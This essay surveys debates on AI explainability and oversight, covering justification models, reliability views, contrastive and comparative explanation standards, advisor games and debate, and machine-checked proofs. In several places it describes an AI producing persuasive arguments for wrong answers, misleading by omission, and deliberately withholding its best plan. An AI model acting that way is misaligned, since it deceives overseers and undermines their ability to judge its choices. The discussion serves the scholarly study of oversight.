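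The proponents think a track record would not help Susan in the same way. She rechecks her reasoning and finds no mistake, but she may have missed one. If she has, the system is probably right about Dave; otherwise it is wrong. She cannot tell which by rechecking. The system was right in 79 percent of disagreements in the earlier calculation, but that figure averages over both situations.

The example is favourable because Dave is in the room, so Susan can ask him whether he loves food. The second model can only infer that he does from the background she typed into his notes, and it would infer the same about a man of that background who cared little for meals. The argument helps Susan by identifying a fact she can check, but it could do harm if she accepted it without checking.

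### Good reasons for each decision, and a bad pattern

The proponents also claim that such arguments serve the purposes of transparency at least as well as transparency itself. This claim is hardest to defend when the purpose is fairness. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680. The second model writes that his score is below 720, a standard the bank could reasonably apply to everyone. But the first model refuses similar white applicants only when their scores fall to about 660. Because either standard would be reasonable, a banker who sees one file at a time would not notice that the model treats Black and white applicants differently.

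The proponents reply that regular audits of the stated reasons would find both thresholds, and that looking inside the model would not settle whether it was fair. Past injustice affects income, wealth and credit, so an accurate predictor of repayment will tend to use race, or a stand-in such as an address, even if the bank's standard is the same for everyone. They think the banker's procedure, rather than the model's, has to be fair. Suppose she refuses everyone below 700, while the model secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, the model does not change her decisions. If one scores 705, she can see that the refusal does not fit her standard and overrule it.

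An audit of reasons works only if the second model cites comparable standards for each applicant, and it may not. It could tell Sam that his savings are low, and tell a white applicant with equally low savings that her steady job makes up for them. Both statements could be true. Comparing approval rates among similar applicants would expose the bias more directly. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* attributes to the philosopher Maya Krishnan the view that data on outcomes are enough to identify bias in a system nobody can explain. Such a comparison does not require transparency, but it examines the system's behavior rather than the merits of Sam's application. Justifying reasons can rule out indefensible decisions, but they are a poor check on bias in choosing among defensible ones.

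People also want transparency so that they can plan. The proponents point out that Sam might learn from a causal account only that his race counted against him, which he cannot change, whereas he would learn from a justification which reasonable standards to meet. This helps him if the banker overrules the model when its reasons are bad, but if she approves whatever it recommends, meeting those standards may not get him the loan.

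On challenging decisions, the proponents hold that how a system reached its output does not affect whether the decision meets the proper standards. *Accuracy is not all you need!* objects that someone may accept all the facts but dispute the reasoning, which requires knowing what it was. If the banker adopts the second model's argument as her own, Sam has some reasoning to dispute. But refuting it does not change the first model, which will make the same recommendation again, and the second model can write a new argument for it.

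Causes and justifications can depend on each other. For example, in 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped a health-care system decide which patients should receive extra resources. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used this as a measure of need. The predictions were accurate, but among patients with the same predicted cost, Black patients were much sicker than white patients.

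The proponents of Justifiable AI use this case to argue against transparency. The researchers could learn how the algorithm estimated costs, but this did not tell them whether it allocated resources correctly. Answering that question takes a moral argument about who should receive the resources. If they should go to the neediest, the algorithm underestimated what Black patients were due. If they should go where they will do the most good, and Black patients' lower use of care meant that these patients would benefit less, cost might be a reasonable proxy.

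This is right, but the causal fact showed which moral question had to be answered. Suppose a second model had generated a separate justification for each allocation. A justification could have truthfully included a patient's diabetes and heart failure but left out that a sicker patient had received nothing. None of the justifications would have needed to mention cost. The useful causal account was that the algorithm predicts spending, which takes only one sentence to state.

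### Rival views of what an overseer needs

Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the system's own reasons, because they think overseers cannot otherwise take responsibility for their decisions. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert ranks a Black applicant, April, among his top three, but a hiring system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can only choose arbitrarily between his own judgement and the system's. If he follows a biased system that he has good grounds to trust, he discriminates without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is then not morally responsible for the discrimination, even though the company employs him to take responsibility for hiring decisions.

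According to them, Herbert needs to know what the system treated as a reason, whether it counted for or against April, and how strongly. He and the system may disagree about a fact, such as April's work experience, or about what a fact implies. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system discounts the Yale degree and also counts the bribe against April's character. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous in this version, discounts the degree too but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. Learning that the system would have recommended April without the bribe would not tell him whether the bribe had discredited her degree, counted against her character, or both.

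A second model that only justifies decisions would not meet this need, because it could give Herbert good reasons for each of the system's top three candidates whether or not bias had kept April out. The real reasons are hard to obtain. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have no reasoning process in the relevant sense, or one that nobody can access or understand. They suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases and taking the reasons from that model. Babic and colleagues expect this to fail, because such tools produce rationalisations, and people lose trust in a system when they discover that its explanations were not faithful.

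Zerilli takes a position between the two, arguing that an everyday explanation need not reproduce the computation but must let people track what the system does. For example, if the stated reason for April's ranking is that she has too little experience, Herbert can add three years to her record and see whether it improves her ranking.

On the reliability view, justification requires neither kind of reason. The view builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies this theory to computer simulations and stresses that one success does not make a process reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general under the name computational reliabilism. On this account, factors outside the algorithm's internal workings justify belief in its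 output. The evidence of reliability includes expert knowledge and sound research practice as well as test scores, so a good score is not sufficient. *Accuracy is not all you need!* gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it scored well, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

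The same paper describes two other versions of the view. The ethicist Alex London argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones would leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed. Loi and colleagues want the public to know what goal a system serves, how its designers turned that goal into specifications and how well it performs, none of which explains an individual output.

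Against the reliability view, *Accuracy is not all you need!* cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was 86 percent accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. Defenders of the view can reply that these people should have deferred, but if overseers should always defer, there is little point in having them. Baum and colleagues add that a system's track record may be hard to establish in fields like hiring, where it is difficult to tell whether a company found the best applicant.

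Robbins denies that a good track record can justify a single act. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, her record is no reason to think the sponge belongs there. According to Robbins, any decision that could do harm needs an explanation, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Yet Robbins also thinks that explainable AI is pointless for such decisions, because an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. That person would reject a refusal based on the applicant's height and neighbourhood, and accept an approval based on low debt relative to savings. But then she could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins would therefore restrict opaque systems to decisions that need no explanation, such as which moles to biopsy.

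Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A law school might agree to use only college grades and test scores but still need help finding the weighting that selects the most talented students. Recognising a good reason is also easier than finding one. Susan would have immediately accepted that Dave's love of food was relevant, but nobody could list in advance everything that might matter to a dying patient.

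Robbins's objection is stronger when the consideration a system cites is unfamiliar. If a diagnostic system cited a particular eye colour, a doctor could not tell whether this was a reason or a coincidence. Robbins suggests that researchers could test the connection and, if it was real, add it to ordinary programs. Until then, the explanation would not help a doctor with a patient to treat.

### When a reason should overturn a better record

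Proponents of Justifiable AI compare System A, which is right 99 percent of the time and gives no reasons, with System B, which is right 80 percent of the time and argues for its answers. When the two disagree, someone who holds the reliability view follows A and treats B's argument as superfluous. The proponents reply that the choice depends on B's argument, because it may show that this is one of the 1 percent of cases in which A is wrong.

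Suppose one of two options is correct and the systems' errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only A is right in 198 and only B is right in 8. When they disagree, the odds before anyone reads B's argument are almost 25 to 1 in favour of A. Reading the argument makes B the better choice only if the reader finds such arguments convincing more than about 25 times as often when B is right as when B is wrong. A reader who accepts every sound argument can accept at most about 4 percent of the unsound ones without doing worse than A alone. If she accepted 10 percent of the unsound ones, she would correct 8 of A's errors but introduce about 20 new ones. Her accuracy would be 97.8 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for a reader who accepted every sound argument and no unsound ones.

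Some reasons easily meet this standard. Suppose A recommends penicillin and B recommends a different antibiotic because the patient is allergic to penicillin. The doctor can check the patient's history without trusting B, and if the allergy is real and severe, penicillin is almost certainly wrong. Similarly, in Robbins's sponge example, a nurse who sees the sponge can spot the mistake without being a better surgeon than the one who left it behind.

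The doctor should also ask how A performs on patients who share the feature that B cites. If A had no information about allergies, its 99 percent accuracy comes mostly from patients without them, and the figure is little evidence about this patient. If A had the information and was still right 99 percent of the time among patients with the same entry in their notes, the entry alone would be a weak reason to overrule A, because recorded allergies are sometimes mistaken.

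An argument that weighs many considerations will rarely be enough. If B's argument is that the patient's age, kidneys and general frailty together favour a gentler drug, the doctor has to weigh these factors, and A's record is evidence that A weighs such factors better than B does.

The reliability view can accommodate all this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI. It says that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to rely on an output, meaning reasons that further information can defeat. People still disagree about how often an overseer can get such information and recognise it.

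Judging an argument is harder when the reader is less capable than the writer. The proponents of Justifiable AI accept that people may fall for bad arguments, and that the second model will supply an argument whether or not the recommendation is right. They reply that a genuine reason has force even if readers cannot reliably tell it from a false one. This is true, but an overseer can act only on the reasons she recognises. They also argue that engineers need not choose between reasons and reliability, because they could add a second model to the 99 percent system. That would be the sensible design, but the overseer would still need to know when to reject the second model's arguments.

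The third reply is that people are better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments than at producing sound ones, which is why journals use peer review. But peer reviewers are roughly as capable as the people they review. If a model were much more capable than its reader, and its training had rewarded arguments that readers accept, it might produce an argument for a wrong answer whose flaw she could not see. She would then accept unsound arguments about as often as sound ones, so B's argument should not change her mind, and at odds of 25 to 1 she should follow A.

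The proponents also expect that an expert could find a mistake of fact or reasoning in any argument for a wrong decision, but the mistake may be an omission. Nearly every treatment has some advantages, so a model can defend the wrong one with true statements and leave out the case for the alternative. Omissions are easier to notice if the argument must compare the recommendation with named alternatives, as the comparative standard requires. The proponents' reply therefore holds when the overseer can check the facts herself and they nearly settle the choice. For longer arguments, it depends on how well people distinguish sound reasons from merely persuasive ones, which a later section examines.

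### Justifying the use of a system

A good reason to give one patient a vasopressor does not settle whether the hospital should use the sepsis system. Babic and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether to use a system. They argue that people can trust a system they do not understand if it is reliable and if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding is also not enough for trust, because a rule for allocating organs could be perfectly clear and still reduce someone's chances for an irrelevant reason, such as driving a red sports car.

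Babic and colleagues describe a queue of 100 patients waiting for organs. White patients in their fifties and in poor health hold the first 50 places, and healthy Black patients in their twenties hold the rest. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. A model might produce a true explanation, that the man in place 12 needs a kidney more urgently than Tom, but this would not justify the queue. They find it hard to see what could, unless the order came from a lottery. They leave open whether a justification should appeal to the procedure, the outcomes or both, because the answer varies with the setting. For example, a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but wrong for organs in ordinary times.

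Justifying a system also means justifying its decisions over time. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Whether the policy is justified therefore depends partly on what caused the disparity. If the hospital then switches to treating the poorest patients first, the overall refusal rates may even out, but it still has to justify changing its rule halfway through.

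Babic and colleagues think people should generally write these justifications themselves, because facts about what most people prefer do not determine what is right. Their view conflicts with using a second model trained on moral philosophy, at least if that model is used to choose the standard as well as apply it. A hospital could avoid the conflict by deciding for itself that extra care should go to those in greatest need, and using the model only to write the argument that a particular patient meets that standard.

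The use of a system can be justified when one of its decisions is not, and a decision can be justified when the use of the system is not. A hospital may be right to use a system that is 99 percent reliable and ethically sound, even though it is wrong about a particular patient. A bank may be right to refuse an applicant even if it should not be using the system that recommended the refusal. Babic and colleagues compare the review of AI decisions to a court of appeal, which examines the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and normally ignores what actually led the judge to the verdict. They allow an exception if there is evidence that the judge took a bribe. The written reasons might still support that verdict, but the bribe would be grounds for reopening the judge's other cases.

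## Showing that a choice is better than any human alternative

The argument's second premise is that an overseer has to decide whether to accept the system's choice over the available alternatives. If so, an explanation is sufficient if it shows that nobody could have proposed a better choice. No author seems to have stated this standard in full, but planning researchers, an AI safety researcher and a legal scholar have each proposed something close to part of it, and their work suggests an exact version.

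### Two conditions

Let H be the set of options that people could propose with the time and tools they have. For the doctor treating sepsis, H includes more fluid, another hour of waiting and whatever her colleagues could suggest before the patient gets worse. An explanation meets the comparative standard if it satisfies two conditions:

- (a) Acceptance: after hearing the explanation, the overseer rates the system's choice at least as high as every option in H.
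- (b) Soundness: no explanation the system could give would win her acceptance for a choice that is in fact worse than some option in H.

Suppose the patient's chance of survival is 80 percent with the vasopressor, 74 percent with more fluid and 70 percent if the doctor waits. The doctor first estimates 72, 78 and 70 percent, so she prefers fluid. The system's explanation cites the patient's weak heart. She checks the scan and changes her estimates to 79 percent for the vasopressor and 73 percent for fluid. The explanation now satisfies the acceptance condition.

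Soundness also depends on how the overseer would have responded to bad explanations that the system did not give, so nobody can establish it by inspecting one good explanation. Suppose a fault had led the system to recommend waiting. It could have told her, truthfully, that fluid may collect in the lungs, that a vasopressor may harm the circulation in the fingers, and that the blood pressure has stopped falling. If she would then have rated waiting highest, the soundness condition fails, even though she was right to accept the vasopressor.

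When both conditions hold, soundness ensures that the choice she accepts is no worse than any option in H. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, since a doctor can meet soundness by rejecting everything and the other condition by believing everything she hears.

"In fact worse" has to mean worse chances given the information available at the time, since a patient can die after the right treatment. A practical version would also allow a margin. If the doctor would never accept a choice more than two percentage points worse than the best option in H, accepting the system's choice lowers the patient's chances by at most two points compared with that option.

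Allowing occasional mistakes would be a larger concession. A doctor who hears only that the system is right 99 percent of the time might rate its choice highest, and she would be wrong in only 1 percent of cases. A track record would then count as an explanation, and the comparative standard would be no different from the reliability view. The two remain distinct only if the explanation has to be about the treatments rather than the system.

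The premise is plausible if H is broad enough. An overseer can usually do nothing, order another test or ask for a different proposal. If H leaves these out, the comparison shows only which of the remaining options is least bad. Even with a broad H, showing that a choice beats the alternatives is not enough when the decision must meet a fixed threshold. A court, for example, may not convict a defendant merely because guilt is more likely than innocence.

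### Naming the alternative

Contrastive explanation is the most developed part of the standard. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. Under this condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that had no counterpart in the actual events that ended without Q. In Miller's example, a program classifies a picture as a crow. The magpie's white colouring explains why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", not the beak, feathers or feet, which both birds have.

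Another philosopher, David Lewis, had proposed citing an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q. He explained why he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford by citing an invitation from Monash University, in Melbourne. But if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice, although it would still satisfy Lewis's rule. Lipton's rule would exclude it, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

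Lipton's rule is about causes, so an answer that satisfies it may show only why the system preferred the vasopressor. The comparative standard needs a version for justifying reasons, which would require the explanation to cite a fact that favours the vasopressor and has no counterpart favouring fluid. One such fact is not always enough. Fluid, unlike the vasopressor, does not endanger the fingers, so the explanation has to show that the differences taken together favour the vasopressor.

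In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much naming the alternative shortens explanations of programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, a program fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that kitchen coffee is preferable to coffee from a shop. Explaining why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's takes only two parts, that it had a card and that using its own was preferable. Winikoff also found some evidence, in an experiment, that people preferred contrastive answers. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none.

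H can still be too large to check one option at a time. If the sepsis system chose among its twelve combinations every four hours for a day, there would be 12⁶, or about three million, possible plans. But *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that people who ask about an alternative normally specify only part of a plan. "Why not give more fluid now?" covers every plan that starts with more fluid, and the patient's weak heart may rule them all out at once.

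*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) comes close to stating the acceptance condition for a single alternative. It defines an explanation as something that lets a person verify either that the planning algorithm would not have produced the alternative or that the alternative is no better than the chosen plan. Only the second would meet the comparative standard, because a treatment can be good even if the algorithm cannot propose it.

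People often leave the alternative unstated, so the system has to guess it. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people short scenarios and questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" The questioner might have expected Frank to open it, Sally to leave it closed, or Sally to turn on the air conditioning. Other people, who knew that Sally had opened the window, judged what could have happened instead. Their judgements best predicted which alternative people thought the questioner meant, explaining 67 percent of the variation, compared with 33 percent for what people expected beforehand. When four language models answered the same questions, their own judgements of what could have happened predicted the alternatives they chose less well, explaining 37 percent of the variation for GPT-5.2 and 3 percent for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A system that guesses wrongly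 might give the doctor a good argument against waiting when she wanted to know about fluid.

### Correcting the overseer's picture

The doctor preferred fluid at first because she didn't know about the weak heart. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines explanation as correcting such differences between a person's model of a task and a robot's. Each model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The robot's plan has the lowest cost in the robot's model but may not in the person's.

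Their example is a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who does not know this will think the robot is wasting time. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in her model too.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. This is stricter than the acceptance condition because the plan must be at least as good as every possible plan, not only those in H. They call a complete explanation monotonic if no further correction to the model could make the plan suboptimal.

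Monotonicity matters because a complete explanation can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. A doctor who is told about the patient's weak heart, but not the poor circulation in their fingers, might wrongly conclude that the vasopressor is best. If an explanation is monotonic, the plan remains optimal even after she learns everything else in the system's model. So if that model is accurate, an overseer who accepts only monotonic explanations satisfies the soundness condition. But the overseer cannot check monotonicity herself, because it depends on facts she has not heard.

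The framework also requires every correction to agree with the robot's model. Without that restriction, a made-up requirement could make a wasteful plan look optimal as easily as a real requirement could.

Finally, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person can plan as well as the robot once she has the right model. This assumption fails when the system is much better than people. Lee Sedol had no false beliefs about the rules of Go for AlphaGo to correct, but neither he nor anyone else could see at once that move 37 was good. Comparing the move only with those a professional would have proposed is easier, though it may still require following many continuations.

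### Letting a rival propose the alternative

In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He contrasts this with a definition based on the person's judgement after long, idealised reflection. Nobody can carry out that reflection, but engineers could train AI systems to produce explanations.

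Taken literally, the definition would make the soundness condition automatically true, because whatever the person accepted would count as good. Christiano does not rely on this literal reading. The proposal works only if people can reliably tell good actions from bad ones using explanations that the system has chosen to be as compelling as possible. This requirement is close to the soundness condition, with idealised reflection as a natural standard for what is "in fact" worse. Christiano leaves open whether a sophisticated system can always justify its conclusions to others or will reach some that it cannot convincingly defend.

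Christiano suggests studying the problem with human experts who do not care about the truth, such as finance professionals advising a consumer. The consumer controls only the experts' incentives. She could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever expert was more persuasive.

Christiano's *Advisor games* proposes a test of whether a system's decisions are understandable. In a medical case, for example, a friendly adviser aiming for a good outcome for the patient and an adversarial adviser aiming for a bad one each propose a diagnosis. A human judge, who doesn't know at the start which adviser is which, questions both and accepts one proposal. The system passes if the judge gets good results however the adversary behaves. By this test, an image-recognition program is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

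The game avoids a difficulty with H, because people do not have to think of the alternative themselves. It also tests soundness directly, since the adversary searches for an argument that will make the judge accept something worse. But the result means little if the adversary is weak. Christiano says the adversary needs all the information that went into building the friendly adviser. Otherwise the judge could win by believing whichever adviser was more eloquent, and that rule would fail as soon as someone built a more eloquent adversary.

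Christiano also found what the essay calls a "glaring flaw", which is that the judge could tell which adviser was honest without learning anything about the patient. Suppose she knows that a certain algorithm gives correct diagnoses and that the friendly adviser uses it. If the advisers disagree about the algorithm's output, she can find the first step where they differ by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation. For a computation of a billion steps, about 30 rounds would isolate a single step, which she could check to see which adviser had run the algorithm honestly.

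This is the track record problem again, because the judge's acceptance depends on trusting the algorithm. Christiano lists several fixes, such as choosing a judge who knows nothing about how well different algorithms perform, but finds none very satisfactory. Debate between AI systems is a later and more developed version of the idea, and it belongs with the evidence on whether people can tell sound reasons from persuasive ones.

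In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that courts should in principle accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuade a panel of experts at least as often as average human judges' opinions do, provided hackers cannot tamper with the AI. The experts, who might be retired judges, would not know which opinions came from the AI. To decide a case, the AI could write its best opinion for each possible outcome and choose the most persuasive one.

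Volokh uses persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which outcome is correct, and thinks that retired judges have long experience of resisting manipulation. The comparative standard is stricter because it requires the AI's choice to be at least as good as the best option people could propose, not just as good as an average judge's. It also requires a panel that a bad opinion can't persuade. Choosing the most persuasive of several opinions makes soundness harder to achieve, because the winner may be the outcome whose weaknesses are easiest to hide rather than the one with the best legal support. The proposal is also a poor model for the doctor, whose question is mostly about facts, because Volokh treats fact-finding separately from applying the law.

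### Contrasting the choice with a likely human answer

A system can also predict what a person would have chosen and explain why its own choice is better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2025) tested this with 628 people recruited online. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences. One of these fictional people, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, which may build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

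The researchers trained a model on the choices of people working without AI and used it to predict what a person would answer. The recommendations came from a simulated AI that was right 71.4 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for unaided people. Each participant did five tasks alone, then fourteen under one of five conditions, then five more alone. One condition had no AI. In the other four, the explanation either only supported the recommendation or contrasted it with the predicted human answer, a random exercise, or the answer the participant had just given.

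On the final tasks, participants who had seen the contrast with the predicted answer were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who had seen the ordinary explanation and 32 percent for those who had worked without AI. The figure was 43 percent for the contrast with the participant's own answer and 41 percent for the contrast with a random exercise. During the fourteen tasks with AI, the contrast with the predicted answer did not improve decisions. Participants were right 56 percent of the time with it and 58 percent with the ordinary explanation, which was not a significant difference. Both groups would have done much better by always following the AI.

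The results were worst when the AI was wrong. Participants followed its bad advice 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. Across the AI conditions, they chose the right exercise in only 14 percent of these tasks, compared with 29 percent for people without AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this happened because, whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the alternative on the screen was even worse, so participants often picked the better of two poor options.

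The best exercise was in H, because unaided people chose it 29 percent of the time. People accepted the recommendation because the explanation compared it with one option from H and left out the best one. Contrasting the AI's choice with the participant's own answer did not reduce acceptance of bad advice either, possibly because direct criticism of that answer was persuasive. This was one experiment on a simple task with non-expert participants, but it shows that a comparison with a likely human answer can fall far short of the comparative standard.

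*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that explanations tend to make people trust a recommendation. Miller thinks contrastive explanation is part of the problem, because it usually gives only the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives (*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, 2023). Miller describes two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster says which decision is right and defends it. Prudence asks what you plan to do, then gives you evidence for and against that option and any others you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather consult, only three chose Bluster.

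Miller proposes that AI work like Prudence. For a patient with a skin lesion, the program might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

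This approach would have helped in the exercise experiment if the participants had asked about the right exercise. It has drawbacks, which Miller acknowledges. It probably takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and people may ignore evidence as readily as they ignore explanations. It also suits decisions that allow time to explore.

Withholding the recommendation is harder to defend when the system is much better than the overseer. A Go player who asked only about moves she was considering might never have asked about move 37. Miller allows the program to suggest options, but an overseer who weighs the evidence on each option unaided may still do it worse than the system. It would be better for such a system to recommend a choice and provide the strongest evidence against it, along with the strongest evidence for each serious alternative. The overseer would still need to be able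 to tell whether anything important was missing.

### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. One was a black-box AI that could not explain how it worked but cured 90 percent of patients, and the other was a human who cured 80 percent. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

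The AI surgeon cures more people than human surgeons do, which gives a patient a good reason to choose it even if nobody can explain a single cut it makes. This justifies her choice of surgeon, but not anything the surgeon does during the operation. Whether that is enough depends on whether the cure rates apply to her.

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the other 10 percent. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* reports that she asked what would follow if the training data contained too many white men and the AI surgeon consistently did worse for other patients. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox", 2021) similarly argues that which surgeon is better depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

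Suppose 80 percent of patients are typical, and the AI surgeon cures 95 percent of them but only 70 percent of the rest. Its overall cure rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90 percent. If the human surgeon cures 80 percent of both groups, an atypical patient who chooses the AI because of its average lowers her chance of a cure by ten percentage points. Sending each patient to the surgeon who is better for her would cure 92 percent of patients, more than either surgeon alone.

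The comparative standard gives the right answer here because it applies to one decision at a time. An average of 90 percent does not show that the AI is at least as good as the human surgeon for an atypical patient. Similarly, the sepsis system's advantage over doctors disappeared among patients whose viable treatments varied widely.

Rudin denies that we must choose between accuracy and explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends designing models to be interpretable from the start, with examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. If people could build an interpretable AI surgeon with a cure rate near 90 percent, it would belong in H and might be the best choice. But that possibility does not help a patient who needs an operation now.

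None of these replies is a good argument for making the AI surgeon illegal. In the example, a ban would lower a typical patient's chance of a cure from 95 to 80 percent. The replies support identifying the patients who would do worse with the AI surgeon and telling them.

### Where beating people is not enough

The standard is only as strong as H. H contains everything people could have proposed, so it is usually larger than the list of options they did propose, and the exercise experiment shows what can happen when the best option is left out. A hospital could ask the doctor and a colleague to write down their own plans before they see the recommendation, which might otherwise narrow their thinking. How far to search depends on the time available, which may be ten minutes at the bedside or several months for a hospital-wide protocol. If the doctor can consult a second AI system, its proposals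 belong in H too, because excluding them would make the first system look better by comparing it with weaker alternatives.

Even a complete H sets only a minimum. Suppose the best human plan gives a patient a 74 percent chance of survival, the system's plan gives her 76 percent, and a treatment that nobody has considered would give her 90 percent. The system's plan can meet the comparative standard while falling 14 percentage points short of the best available. It still gives her a better chance of survival than she would have had without the system, so the shortfall is a reason to keep searching, and to use a rival adviser capable of finding the better treatment, but not to reject the plan. A system could also deliberately hold back its best plan and still meet the standard.

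"At least as good" is harder to apply when people disagree about values, but sometimes the disagreement does not matter. Suppose that 20 percent of patients die with the vasopressor and 6 percent lose fingers, while 26 percent die with fluid and 1 percent lose fingers. For every hundred patients, the vasopressor prevents six deaths but causes five more people to lose fingers. Fluid would be better only for someone who thought losing fingers was more than 1.2 times as bad as dying. An explanation that set out this calculation could satisfy almost everyone without settling exactly how bad it is to lose fingers.

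No such calculation would settle whether Dave, the man with late-stage cancer, should accept chemotherapy, because the answer depends on how he values extra years against the pleasure of meals. Miller concedes that evidence for and against each option does not help determine such values. An explanation can show which treatment is better if Dave cares more about meals, but he has to decide whether he does.

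A committee that decides by majority vote can also lack a top choice, even when each member has one. Suppose three doctors rank treatments A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every treatment loses to another, so no choice can satisfy the acceptance condition unless an explanation changes someone's mind. Hospitals and agencies would therefore have to decide whose ranking counts before they could apply the standard.

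The system may also have the wrong goal. The sepsis system minimises the risk of death in hospital. Suppose 80 percent of patients given one treatment leave hospital alive but only 50 percent are alive a year later, while for a second treatment the figures are 74 and 60 percent. An explanation based on hospital survival would support the first treatment, even though fewer patients survive the year, and every statement in it could be true. If the doctor accepted it, the soundness condition would fail, because the first treatment is worse by the measure that matters to the patient.

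The framework of Chakraborti and colleagues makes this mistake easy to overlook because it treats the goal as part of the robot's model. An explanation may therefore "correct" a person whose goal was right all along. The framework does allow the person to negotiate and have the robot's model changed instead. To do that, the doctor has to know which measure the system used, but she can object to counting only deaths in hospital without understanding anything about the network.

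## Knowing that an answer is right without understanding why

Mathematics is the clearest test of the argument's third premise, that people can use reasons to decide whether to accept a system's choice without full understanding. In 2026, AI systems began to produce long proofs that nobody has read but a program can check in full.

### How a program checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs, in which every step follows from a few axioms by the rules of logic. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

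A very small theorem and its proof fit on one line of Lean:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It means that if `h` is a proof that p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The rest is the proof, which builds the required object from `h`. The right half of `h` proves q and the left half proves p, so the right half goes first. If `h.left` came first, Lean would report an error, because that position needs a proof of q.

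A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps, and Lean accepts the theorem only if the kernel accepts all of them. People have to trust the kernel but not the author, because the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or how persuasive they are.

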